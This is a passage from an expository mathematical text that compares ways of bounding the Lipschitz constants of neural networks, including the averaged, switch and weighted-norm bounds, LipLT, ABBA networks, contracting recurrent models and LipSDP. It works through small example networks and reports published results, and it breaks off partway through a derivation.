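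The limit is also smaller than the reduction from ReLU in the ideal case, where the layers are unrelated and each is dominated by one singular value. The norms of the merged matrices are then tiny compared with the product of the separate norms, so the averaged bound is smaller than the product bound by nearly the full factor of 2 per activation. The formal constant is smaller than the product bound by a factor of about π per activation. Over ten layers, the total factors are 512 and about 30,000.

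The averaged bound grows with every αⱼ, and Combettes and Pesquet conclude that activations with α of at most ½ are better for stability than those with a larger α. This holds for the bound, but the true constant can fall as α rises. Without its activation, network C would be the linear map 2x, with α = 0 and constant 2. Adding ReLU raises α to ½ and lowers the true constant to 1.

### A sharper theorem for neuron-by-neuron activations

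Most activations act on each neuron separately, and Combettes and Pesquet prove a smaller bound for them. If the input to a neuron changes from s to t, its output changes by some multiple λ of t − s. The multiple is the average slope between s and t, so it lies between the lowest slope, 1 − 2α, and 1. For a whole layer, the multiples form a diagonal matrix Λ, and the change in the network's output is exactly

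Wₘ Λₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ … Λ₁ W₁ (x − y).

By the convexity argument from the hardness proof, the norm of this matrix is largest when every λ is at one end of its range. This gives the bound

L(f) ≤ the maximum of ‖Wₘ Λₘ₋₁ … Λ₁ W₁‖ over all diagonal matrices Λᵢ with entries 1 − 2αᵢ or 1.

We can call it the switch bound. For ReLU, the entries are 0 or 1, and the switch bound is the formal global Lipschitz constant. For sine and the absolute value, the entries are −1 or 1, and the switch bound can still improve on the product bound, although the averaged bound cannot. For example, if the absolute value replaces ReLU in network A, every choice of signs gives the Jacobian (±4, ±4), so the switch bound is 5.66 and the averaged bound is 16.49.

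The switch bound is never larger than the averaged bound. Each matrix Λ equals (1 − α)I + αD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries −1 or 1. Since D is nonexpansive, the proof of the averaged bound applies to every choice of switches.

| Network | True constant | ‖W₂W₁‖ | Switch bound | Averaged bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 11.07 | 16.49 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
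| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the three bounds can be smaller than ‖Wₘ…W₁‖, because setting every switch to 1 gives this value. The true constant can be smaller. In network C it is 1, while ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ is 2, because no input turns on both neurons. Comparing a bound with ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ therefore shows how much these methods could still improve, but not how far the bound is from the true constant.

The switch bound is NP-hard to compute for ReLU because it equals the formal constant. The averaged bound is larger but needs only the m(m+1)/2 norms.

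Combettes and Pesquet compared the bounds on small ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. These networks have 16 hidden neurons, so there are only 65,536 switch patterns to try. They drew all weights from a normal distribution and repeated the test 1,000 times.

| Quantity, divided by the product bound | Mean | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged bound | 0.67 | 0.51 |
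| Switch bound | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ | 0.37 | 0.12 |

On average, the averaged bound is a third lower than the product bound, and the switch bound is more than half lower. With three layers, the averaged bound could in principle fall to 0.25 of the product bound, but it never fell below 0.51. Its four terms average 0.67, and the terms with no break and with two breaks have means of 0.37 and 1, so the other two average 0.65. The bound stays high because merging just two of these random matrices reduces the norm by only about a third. The test did not include the true constants, which may be well below the switch bound.

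### Networks with nonnegative weights

Finding the worst switches is easy if no weight is negative. Each entry of the matrix Wₘ Λₘ₋₁ … Λ₁ W₁ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and switches along it. When all switches are 1, no paths cancel. Any other setting can only bring the entries closer to zero, which can't increase the norm. The switch bound is therefore ‖Wₘ…W₁‖, which power iteration can compute.

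For ReLU networks with nonnegative weights, this bound equals the true constant. If every input coordinate is positive and large enough, every neuron connected to the inputs by some path is on, whatever the biases are. The Jacobian at that input is Wₘ…W₁, so the true constant is at least ‖Wₘ…W₁‖. For Network A, the bound and the true constant are both 5.66. The NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to such networks because it requires negative weights in the first matrix.

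Combettes and Pesquet prove the formula under the weaker condition that all paths to the same output have the same sign. Network C meets this condition because one path multiplies 1 by 1 and the other −1 by −1. The switch bound is ‖W₂W₁‖ = 2, but the true constant is 1. So under the weaker condition, the formula gives a valid bound but not always the exact constant.

For networks with arbitrary signs, we can replace every weight with its absolute value, written |W|. No path then contributes less than before, and so

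switch bound ≤ ‖ |Wₘ| × … × |W₁| ‖.

The bound with absolute values also needs only one norm, but it can be larger than the product bound because taking absolute values removes all cancellation. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has norm √2, and its absolute value has norm 2. For two such layers in a row, the product bound is 2 and the bound with absolute values is 4.

The formula for nonnegative weights can fail if the activation mixes neurons. Combettes and Pesquet give an example with the positive matrices

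W₁ with rows (1, 3) and (3, 3), and W₂ with rows (10, 2) and (7, 4).

The activation reflects the two coordinates, applies tanh to each, and reflects them back. Like tanh, it has α = ½. ‖W₂W₁‖ is 54.72, but a small change to the input (−3.4, 2) produces an output change 58.18 times as large. At that input, tanh is nearly flat in one of the reflected coordinates. After the reflection, the weights no longer all have the same sign, so flattening that coordinate removes a contribution that had partly cancelled the other. The averaged bound of 60.50 still holds, and it is tighter than the product bound of 66.29. If we move the reflections into the weight matrices, tanh again acts on each coordinate separately, and the switch bound is 59.54.

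### What nonnegative weights cost

Nonnegative weights make the constant easy to compute, but they limit what the network can learn. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so with these weights, raising an input to the network can never lower an output. Such a network can't compute the absolute value, which network B does. In an image classifier, making a pixel brighter could never lower the score of any class. A bright pixel could still count against a class, but only by raising the scores of the other classes more.

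Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, used nonnegative networks to recognize hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. Limiting the norms of the weight matrices during training controlled the Lipschitz constant, and the resulting system balanced accuracy and robustness well. On standard image datasets, however, purely nonnegative networks were substantially less accurate and less robust than ABBA, an almost nonnegative design.

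The name ABBA describes the layout of the weight matrices. A matrix W with mixed signs equals A − B, where A and B have no negative entries. The ABBA form replaces W with a larger matrix that has the blocks A and B in the top row and B and A in the bottom row. This matrix maps x stacked on −x to Wx stacked on −Wx. An odd activation such as tanh preserves this pairing, so the next layer can repeat the step. The network needs negative weights only to create −x at the start and to combine the two halves at the end. Neacșu shows that any fully connected or convolutional network has an ABBA form, though the layers are larger.

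Rewriting a trained network in this form does not tighten its bound. If matrix A holds the positive entries of W and matrix B holds the absolute values of the negative ones, then A + B = |W|, and the combined matrices have the same norm as |Wₘ| × … × |W₁|. For network B, this would give a bound of 2, while the averaged bound is 1. The benefit comes from controlling this norm, which is quick to compute, while training the network.

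Pesquet reports in *ABBA Neural Networks* that, in tests on four image datasets, networks trained this way held up better than other leading defences against adversaries who know the weights. ABBA networks are also universal approximators, meaning that large enough ones can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Neacșu reports that they compete with robust networks whose weights can have any sign, but describes their performance as excellent only for small models.

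### The loop-transformation bound

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, arrive at the same recursion from control theory. Their method, LipLT, uses a step that control engineers call a loop transformation. If an activation φ has slopes between a and b, it subtracts a linear function whose slope is halfway between them:

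ψ(t) = φ(t) − ½(a + b)t.

The slopes of ψ lie between −½(b − a) and ½(b − a). For ReLU, ψ(t) = ½|t|, which is the remainder in the averaged split. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the LipLT bound equals the averaged bound for ordinary chains of layers with slopes between 0 and 1.

They also show that, for a 2-layer chain, no other choice of slope to subtract gives a smaller bound. For network A, subtracting nothing gives the product bound of 16.49. Subtracting ½t gives 11.07, while subtracting t gives 22.15, which is worse than the product bound.

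The two methods differ when the activation's highest slope is below 1. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has slopes between 0 and ¼. LipLT uses both limits, and its bound for two layers is ⅛(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖). The averaged bound with α = ½ is four times larger. Multiplying the activation by 4 and dividing the next weight matrix by 4 removes this difference, as with swish, but LipLT does not need the rescaling.

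LipLT also covers layers with skip connections, which add a linear function of the layer's input to its output. For the ReLU layer h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wx), the bound is

‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖ ‖W‖,

while bounding the two parts separately gives ‖H‖ + ‖G‖ ‖W‖. For example, x − σ(x) is x for negative x and 0 otherwise, so its constant is 1. Treating the parts separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, but LipLT gives ½ + ½ = 1. The improvement comes from the identity part of ReLU, ½x, which cancels half of the skip connection.

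The recursion needs norms of matrix products. Power iteration, which works here only for Euclidean norms, can compute them without forming the products by passing a vector forward through the layers and then backward. Many of these passes use the same layers, so a graphics processor can run them together. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but Fazlyab and colleagues report that their parallel version takes about as long as computing the product bound. During training, they save the vectors from one step to the next. The weights change little between steps, so a few iterations are enough.

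For certificates, Fazlyab and colleagues bound how fast the difference between two class scores can change, separately for every pair of classes. Only the last step of the recursion differs from pair to pair, because the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix replaces the matrix itself. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten classes to 19,900 for 200 classes, and they list the resulting computation as a limitation.

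They trained ReLU networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (images in 200 classes), and compared the bounds. Every value in the table bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change. The third and fourth columns give √2 times a bound for the whole network, and the last column averages the separate LipLT bounds for all pairs of scores.

| Dataset | Weight matrices | From the product bound | From LipLT | Gain | Largest possible gain | LipLT for each pair |
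|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 | 64 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 128 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 | 512 | 9.5 |

The LipLT bound is 6 to 34 times smaller than the product bound, well short of the limit of a factor of 2 per activation. On MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, treating each pair separately makes the bound more than 6 times smaller again. The comparison favours LipLT somewhat, because Fazlyab and colleagues included the LipLT bounds in the training objective, so training reduced them directly and the product bound only indirectly.

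The training objective rewards large certified radii, which are calculated from the score margins and the bounds for each pair. On MNIST, the trained network classified 63.4 percent of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.58. The best competing method reached 55.8 percent, and both had an ordinary accuracy of 96.3 percent. If the product bound replaces LipLT in the certificates for the same network, barely 1 percent of the images are classified correctly with a certified radius that large.

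On CIFAR-10, with a much smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the certified share was 64.2 percent. The best competing method reached 63.8 percent with a much larger network, and the best competitor of the same design reached 60.7 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet at the same radius, the certified share was 18.0 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the best competitor. Fazlyab and colleagues call this result on par with the state of the art, but four of the five competing methods did better. Their network's ordinary accuracy was also low, at 24.0 percent, while the best competitor reached 36.9 percent.

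## Weighted norms between the layers

For network A, the averaged bound is 11.07, almost twice the true constant of 5.66. Rescaling a single neuron removes this gap entirely.

ReLU satisfies σ(dt) = dσ(t) for every positive number d. If we multiply a neuron's bias and incoming weights by d, its output becomes d times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by d cancels this, so the network still computes the same function. But the norms of the two weight matrices change. In network A, rescaling the second neuron with d = 4 gives

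W₁ = diag(4, 4) and W₂ = [1 1].

The change lowers the product bound from 16.49 to 4 × √2 ≈ 5.66, which is the true constant. Both matrices now weight the two hidden coordinates equally.

Rescaling in the wrong direction makes the bound worse. With d = ¼, the matrices become diag(4, ¼) and [1 16], and the product bound rises to 64.1. We therefore want the best scaling of all hidden neurons at once. Let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix with one positive weight for each neuron in hidden layer i. (The diagonal matrix of activation slopes is Λ, as in the last section.) Rescaling every neuron by its weight turns Wᵢ into DᵢWᵢDᵢ₋₁⁻¹, and the weighted product bound is

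the minimum of ‖D₁W₁D₀⁻¹‖ × ‖D₂W₂D₁⁻¹‖ × … × ‖DₘWₘDₘ₋₁⁻¹‖ over all positive diagonal D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁.

D₀ and Dₘ are identity matrices, because the inputs and outputs keep their original scale. Only the ratios of the weights within a layer matter, because doubling all of them doubles one norm and halves the next, which leaves the product of the norms unchanged.

### Why the weights are diagonal

The rescaling argument works only for ReLU and similar functions, but the bound also holds for tanh and every other nonexpansive activation that acts on each neuron separately. The general proof changes the norm instead of the network. It measures a difference z between two vectors in hidden layer i by ‖Dᵢz‖. Then ‖DᵢWᵢDᵢ₋₁⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which Wᵢ stretches a difference, with the input measured in the norm for layer i−1 and the output in the norm for layer i.

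Multiplying these factors gives a valid bound if the activation never increases a weighted distance. The activation turns a difference z into Λz, where Λ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Diagonal matrices commute, so DΛz = ΛDz, which is never longer than Dz.

A general matrix does not commute with Λ, so the argument fails. Suppose we measure the difference z between two points by the norm √((z₁ + z₂)² + (0.1z₂)²). The points (0, 0) and (1, −1) are then only 0.1 apart, because the coordinate differences cancel in the sum z₁ + z₂. ReLU leaves (0, 0) in place but moves (1, −1) to (1, 0). Turning off the second neuron removes the cancellation, and the distance grows tenfold, to 1.

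Diagonal weights can also fail if the activation mixes neurons. The half-identity, half-rotation activation from the last section gives network A a Lipschitz constant of 10.4, which exceeds the weighted bound of 5.66.

Weighting the norms cannot lower the bound below the formal global Lipschitz constant, which is the largest Jacobian norm over all activation patterns. Each Dᵢ commutes with the switches and cancels against Dᵢ⁻¹, so the formal constant is the same for every choice of Dᵢ, and every weighted product is at least as large.

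### The best weights for the maximum norm

If the maximum norm measures both inputs and outputs, one pass through the layers finds the best weights. Start with v₀, a vector of ones, and compute

vᵢ = |Wᵢ| vᵢ₋₁, so that vᵢ = |Wᵢ| … |W₁| 1.

Entry k of vᵢ limits how much neuron k can change when no input changes by more than 1. Now set Dᵢ = diag(1/vᵢ), which measures each neuron's change as a fraction of this limit. (If an entry of vᵢ is zero, no input affects that neuron and we can remove it.)

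The norm of DᵢWᵢDᵢ₋₁⁻¹ is its largest row sum of absolute values. Row k sums to entry k of |Wᵢ|vᵢ₋₁ divided by entry k of vᵢ, which is 1. All factors except the last are therefore exactly 1. The last is the largest entry of |Wₘ|vₘ₋₁, which is the largest row sum of |Wₘ| … |W₁|. So the bound is

‖ |Wₘ| × … × |W₁| ‖,

the absolute-value bound from the last section.

No other weights give a smaller bound. The maximum norm of a matrix depends only on the absolute values of its entries, so we can replace each Wᵢ by |Wᵢ| without changing any factor. The product of the factors is then at least the norm of the product of the matrices, in which all the weights cancel.

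For network A, v₁ = (4, 1), so D₁W₁ is the identity, with norm 1, and W₂D₁⁻¹ = [4 4] has norm 8. The weighted bound is therefore 8, which is the true constant, while the unweighted bound is 20. For the sum norm, the same calculation goes backward through the transposed matrices, with Dᵢ = diag(|Wᵢ₊₁|ᵀ … |Wₘ|ᵀ 1). In network A this gives the weights (1, 4) and lowers the bound from 16 to 4, which is again the true constant.

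Pintore and Després prove without weights that, in these two norms, the absolute-value bound never exceeds the product bound. The result also follows from the weighted bounds, because setting all weights to 1 gives the product bound and choosing the best weights gives the absolute-value bound.

### The Euclidean norm

For the Euclidean norm, we can find the best weights with a semidefinite program. Write A ⪯ B if B − A has no negative eigenvalues, and let Tᵢ = Dᵢ² hold the squared weights. The statement ‖DᵢWᵢDᵢ₋₁⁻¹‖ ≤ 1 means that ‖DᵢWᵢz‖² ≤ ‖Dᵢ₋₁z‖² for every z, which is the same as

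WᵢᵀTᵢWᵢ ⪯ Tᵢ₋₁.

Multiplying all of a layer's norm weights by a constant increases one adjacent factor and decreases the other by the same ratio, so we can choose the constants to make the first factor at most L and every later factor at most 1. Setting T₀ = L²I and Tₘ = I gives these conditions the same form for every layer. If the resulting inequalities hold for i = 1, …, m, then L is a valid Lipschitz bound. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns L² and T₁, …, Tₘ₋₁, so minimizing L² is a convex problem.

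We can solve it by hand for network A. Let T₁ = diag(t₁, t₂). The inequality for the second layer requires T₁ to be at least the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (4, 16), which holds exactly when 1/t₁ + 16/t₂ ≤ 1. The first layer requires 16t₁ ≤ L² and t₂ ≤ L². Together, these three inequalities give 32/L² ≤ 1, so the smallest possible L is √32 ≈ 5.66. This minimum occurs at t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 32, whose square roots are in the ratio 1 to 4.

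For networks B and C, weights do not help. With weights d₁ and d₂, the product of the two norms is

√(d₁² + d₂²) × √(1/d₁² + 1/d₂²),

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at least d₁/d₁ + d₂/d₂ = 2. Equal weights already reach 2. The true constant is 1 in both networks, but the excess comes from the signs of the weights and from an impossible activation pattern, and rescaling neurons changes neither.

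In the Euclidean norm, the absolute-value bound can be larger than the product bound, as the last section showed. The weighted product bound is never larger than either. To prove this, suppose first that no weight is negative, and let x be the input direction that W = Wₘ…W₁ stretches most. Send x forward through the matrices to get zᵢ = Wᵢ…W₁x, then send the output back through the transposes to get pᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ…Wₘᵀzₘ. For each neuron, take the squared weight to be its entry of pᵢ divided by its entry of zᵢ. (If some entries are zero, a limiting argument covers the case.)

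The matrix Tᵢ₋₁ − WᵢᵀTᵢWᵢ then has no positive entries off the diagonal, and it maps the positive vector zᵢ₋₁ to zero. A symmetric matrix with these two properties has no negative eigenvalues, so all the inequalities hold. At the input, p₀ = WᵀWx = ‖W‖²x, which gives L = ‖W‖. For network A, the recipe again gives the squared weights 2 and 32.

When some network weights are negative, the recipe uses the matrices |Wᵢ| instead. The resulting norm weights also work for the original matrices, because taking absolute values of a matrix and a vector never reduces the magnitude of any entry of their product. For ReLU networks with nonnegative weight matrices, the weighted product bound is exact at any depth.

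Weighted norms help most when some neurons have large incoming and small outgoing weights while others have the reverse. In a wide layer with random weights, all neurons are statistically alike, so the best norm weights are nearly equal. They barely tighten the bound and leave the misalignment between random layers in place.

### Weights in the averaged bound

The averaged bound splits ReLU into ½z plus a remainder that multiplies each coordinate by ½ or −½. Both parts are diagonal, so weights pass through them too. For two layers the bound becomes

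½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂D₁⁻¹‖ ‖D₁W₁‖).

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, because D₁ cancels when the two matrices merge.

| Network | True constant | Product bound | Averaged bound | Weighted product bound | Weighted averaged bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.66 | 16.49 | 11.07 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Combining weighted norms with averaged activations gives the exact Lipschitz constant for networks A and B, although neither method alone is exact for both. The weights correct the mismatch in scale in A, and averaging accounts for the cancellation of signs in B. Both methods fail on network C because of the impossible activation pattern with slope 2.

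In deeper networks, the recursion for the averaged bound still works if we measure each run of merged matrices with the weights at its two ends. Any positive weights give a valid bound, including those from the semidefinite program above. The weights that minimize the bound are harder to find, because the bound is a sum of products of several norms.

For the maximum and sum norms, we can instead choose the best weights separately for every term of the sum. Each term is a product bound for a shorter network in which some matrices have merged, so its best weighted value is an absolute-value bound for the merged matrices. The average of these values is a bound that Pintore and Després derived without using weights. We can call it the combined bound. For two layers it is

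½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖ |W₂| |W₁| ‖).

The combined bound provably never exceeds the averaged bound or the absolute-value bound. It was also tested on networks that approximate x² for inputs between 0 and 1, where the true constant is known. The smallest of these computes x − ¼g(x), where g is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. Writing the tent as g(x) = 1 − σ(2x − 1) − σ(1 − 2x) gives the matrices W₁ = [2; −2; 1] and W₂ = [¼ ¼ 1]. Here W₂W₁ = 1 and |W₂||W₁| = 2, so the combined bound is 1.5, which equals the true constant. The product bound is 3.

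Deeper versions add narrower tents to improve the approximation. The table gives results for one of these deeper versions and two other kinds of network, all in the maximum norm. The random networks have the same layer sizes as those in the last section, and their values are averages over 1,000 networks, divided by the product bound.

| Network | Product bound | Averaged bound | Absolute-value bound | Combined bound | For comparison |
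|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of x², 7 layers | 2,049 | 66.0 | 7 | 1.98 | true constant 1.98 |
| Random weights, 3 layers | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.29 | formal constant 0.14 |
| Convolutional, trained on MNIST | 638,800 | 100,700 | 160,200 | 38,320 | unknown |

The combined bound is exact for the x² networks at every published depth, from two to seven layers. This exactness depends on how the weights represent the function. When Pintore and Després wrote the same tent as σ(2x) − σ(4x − 2), the combined bound grew linearly with depth and all the other bounds grew exponentially, even though the true constant stays below 2. For networks that approximate the product xy, every bound grew exponentially. On random networks, the combined bound is on average about twice the formal constant.

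The convolutional network has two max-pooling layers, which replace each block of values by its maximum. Pintore and Després write this maximum as half the sum of the values in the block plus a remainder, and bound both parts by a matrix of ones. For a two-by-two block, this matrix has norm 4 in the maximum norm, although taking a maximum never increases a distance in that norm. Using a constant of 1 instead of 4 for each pooling layer would lower the product bound 16-fold, to about 40,000, which is close to the combined bound. Part of the combined bound's apparent gain over the product bound therefore comes from how the comparison handles pooling. The absolute-value bound could handle pooling more simply by using the vectors vᵢ. If vᵢ limits the change in each value, then the maximum of a block changes by at most the largest of these limits.

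Penalizing large weights during training reduced all the bounds. The strongest penalty reduced this network's combined bound from 38,320 to 2,307. Networks trained with this penalty had test accuracies of 95 to 97 percent, compared with 97 to 98 percent without it.

Like the averaged bound, the combined bound has 2^(m−1) terms, and a similar recursion avoids adding them one by one. In the maximum norm, the constant of a network is the largest of the constants of its separate outputs, and for a single output the norm of a row is simply the sum of its absolute values. Starting from a vector of ones, u₀, and u₁ = |W₁|u₀, compute

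uⱼ = ½|Wⱼ|uⱼ₋₁ + ¼|WⱼWⱼ₋₁|uⱼ₋₂ + … + (1/2^(j−1))|Wⱼ…W₂|u₁ + (1/2^(j−1))|Wⱼ…W₁|u₀.

Entry k of uₘ bounds the Lipschitz constant of output k, so the largest entry bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network. This largest entry never exceeds the combined bound, because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The calculation requires only the m(m+1)/2 merged matrices.

### Weights on the inputs and outputs

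We can choose whichever weights on the hidden neurons give the smallest bound, because those weights are used only in the proof. Changing the weights on the inputs or outputs changes which Lipschitz constant we are bounding, because they define how we measure the size of a change.

Weighted norms matter when the inputs have different units. Suppose both inputs of network A are lengths in metres. If we switch x₁ to millimetres and adjust its weights to match, the Jacobian with both neurons on changes from [4 4] to [0.004 4], and the Lipschitz constant drops from 5.66 to about 4, even though the network's predictions stay the same. Without a sensible common scale for the inputs, a single Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness.

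One remedy is to divide each input's change by its expected error. Suppose x₁ is accurate to within 0.1 and x₂ to within 0.5. The input weights are then D₀ = diag(10, 2), and a change has size at most 1 in the weighted maximum norm when neither input changes by more than its error. The Jacobian in these units is [4 4]D₀⁻¹ = [0.4 2], so the constant is 2.4, and errors within these limits change the output by at most 2.4. The unweighted constant of 8 would give a bound of 8 × 0.5 = 4, because it applies the larger error, 0.5, to both inputs.

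Input weights can also isolate the effect of one input. As the weight on x₂ grows, an input change of fixed norm can include less change in x₂, and the Euclidean constant of network A approaches 4, the constant for changes in x₁ alone. *Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Pesquet and co-authors, 2022) is about this kind of analysis.

Weights on the outputs can make an error in one prediction count more than an error in another. Combettes and Pesquet prove that the switch bound holds for these weighted output norms and any norm on the inputs of a finite network. Their absolute-value bound also holds for weighted outputs, provided the input norm does not depend on the signs of the coordinates. In the weighted product bound, we only need to replace the identity matrices D₀ and Dₘ with the chosen weights. In the semidefinite program, we set T₀ = L²D₀²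 and Tₘ = Dₘ².

### Recurrent and implicit networks

A recurrent network feeds its output back into itself. In the simplest case it repeats the step

x ← Ψ(Wx + Bu),

where u is the input, x is the network's internal state and Ψ is the activation. An implicit network, also called a deep equilibrium model, uses as its output a fixed point of this step, a state x that the step leaves unchanged. Such a network is well defined only if there is exactly one fixed point for every input.

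By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the step has a unique fixed point if it is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies every distance by at most some ρ < 1. The distance may use any norm, so the choice of weights can decide whether the proof succeeds. For example, let W have rows (0, 4) and (0.1, 0). Its spectral norm is 4, so the unweighted test fails. With the weights 1 and √40 ≈ 6.3, the matrix DWD⁻¹ has norm √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the step is a contraction for ReLU and every other nonexpansive activation applied to each neuron separately. W multiplies a change in the second coordinate by 4 as it moves to the first, then by 0.1 as it moves back, and the weights spread the net factor of 0.4 evenly over the two steps.

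The layer inequality now has the same weights on both sides, because the output of the layer is also its next input:

WᵀTW ⪯ ρ²T.

*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions of this kind for two common types of recurrent network, allowing the norm to use a full matrix P as well as diagonal weights. For networks that update in discrete steps, if the activation's slopes can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the condition holds for some P exactly when it holds for some diagonal weights, so allowing a full matrix has no benefit.

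The slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1, and Gokhale and colleagues show that using this fact admits more weight matrices than assuming only that the activation is nonexpansive, with slopes between −1 and 1. For example, suppose the state of a single ReLU neuron changes continuously at the rate −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu), with W = −5. The gap between two trajectories shrinks at rate 1 while the neuron is off and at rate 6 while it is on. An activation with slope −1 would turn the −5 into +5, and the gap would grow at rate 4. A condition that allows every nonexpansive activation must therefore exclude this matrix.

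This example also shows that a fixed point can exist when the discrete step is not a contraction. With Bu = 1, the fixed point is x = 1/6. The step x ← σ(−5x + 1), starting from 0, alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while the continuous version converges to 1/6. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every matrix that meets one of their discrete-step conditions also meets the corresponding continuous-time condition. For symmetric W, the continuous network contracts whenever the largest eigenvalue is below 1, however negative the others are. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo had earlier analysed continuous-time networks in the sum and maximum norms.

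For some matrices, no choice of weights makes the distance shrink in every case. Let W have rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). When only the first neuron is on, the second coordinate feeds into the first with a factor of 4, and the distance shrinks only if the squared weight of the second coordinate is more than 4 times that of the first. When only the second neuron is on, the squared weight of the first must be more than 4 times that of the second. Gokhale and colleagues prove that even a full matrix P cannot make the distance shrink in both cases.

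If the step is a contraction in a weighted norm, the same weights also bound the Lipschitz constant of the implicit network. Let x and x′ be the fixed points for inputs u and u′. Then

‖D(x − x′)‖ ≤ ρ‖D(x − x′)‖ + ‖DB(u − u′)‖,

and moving the first term on the right to the left gives ‖D(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖DB(u − u′)‖/(1 − ρ). If a last matrix C turns the state into the output, the constant of the whole network is at most ‖CD⁻¹‖ ‖DB‖/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit.

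Gokhale and colleagues also give a formula that produces exactly the matrices W that satisfy their condition for continuous-time networks with slopes between 0 and 1. Training can adjust the formula's free parameters while the network remains contracting. To make the implicit network more flexible, they use a second network to compute these parameters from each input. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images made by altering the originals, the implicit network reached 82.3 percent accuracy with 134,000 parameters, while an earlier one reached 82.0 percent with 854,000. But when W depends on the input, the global bound above, which certificates use, no longer applies. The output is only guaranteed to have a finite Lipschitz constant near each input.

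### Passing the weights on during training

For a trained network, we look for the weights after the matrices are fixed. One can also reverse the order, choosing the weights first and building matrices that satisfy the layer inequalities. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, do this for state-space models, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each layer keeps a state x that carries information forward:

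xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and yₜ = σ(Cxₜ + Euₜ).

Each layer measures changes in its input using a matrix Q from the previous layer, and passes a new matrix to the next. The first matrix is L²I and the last is I, as in the semidefinite program above. If every layer satisfies its inequality and all states start at zero, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L. A single layer may have a norm above 1 if the others compensate, which a separate limit of 1 on each layer would not allow.

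The matrices Q need not be diagonal, even though the earlier example showed that ReLU can increase distances in a non-diagonal norm. This is possible because the inequality for each layer also contains a positive diagonal matrix V, which accounts for the activation, while Q measures only the activation's output. Q must satisfy Q ⪯ 2V, where the factor 2 is allowed because the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1. If a layer has no state and Q = V, the condition reduces to the layer inequality WᵢᵀTᵢWᵢ ⪯ Tᵢ₋₁.

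Yoshino and colleagues tested the guarantee by searching for parameters and inputs that maximize the Jacobian norm when the prescribed bound is 1. In networks of 1 to 8 layers, every search ended with a norm between 0.996 and 1, so the bound is nearly attainable within this family of networks. Because the search could change the parameters as well as the input, it does not show that the bound is tight for a given trained network.

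In a second test, they trained two-layer networks to imitate a system with memory, whose state is α times the previous state plus the new input. They compared LipSSM with LipKernel, an earlier convolutional design by Pauli and co-authors that also passes matrices between layers but uses only a limited number of past steps. Both had a prescribed bound of 10.

| Memory α | Constant the system requires | Largest Jacobian norm found, LipSSM | Error, LipSSM | Error, best LipKernel |
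|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.0031 | 0.43 |

The errors are normalized mean squared errors, so lower is better. LipSSM was far more accurate in every case, but it took about ten times as long to train and to run. Its advantage can't come only from its longer memory, because it was also much more accurate at α = 0.1, where the past hardly matters. At that setting, the prescribed bound of 10 was about nine times the largest Jacobian norm found in the trained network.

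## Semidefinite programs that use both ideas

Weighted norms give the exact constant for network A, and averaging gives it for network B. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) combines the two ideas in one semidefinite program, LipSDP. LipSDP describes each activation by an inequality and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities.

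### One inequality per neuron

Take a 2-layer network and two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by Δy = W₁Δx. Let Δz be the difference between the neurons' outputs, so that the network's output changes by W₂Δz. The average slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δzₖ always lies between 0 and Δyₖ, and therefore

Δzₖ(Δyₖ − Δzₖ) ≥ 0 for every neuron k.

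This is firm nonexpansiveness (α = ½) for a single neuron. The averaged bound uses only the sum of these inequalities over a layer, while LipSDP gives each one its own multiplier tₖ ≥ 0. Suppose some number L satisfies

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2t₁Δz₁(Δy₁ − Δz₁) + … + 2tₙΔzₙ(Δyₙ − Δzₙ)

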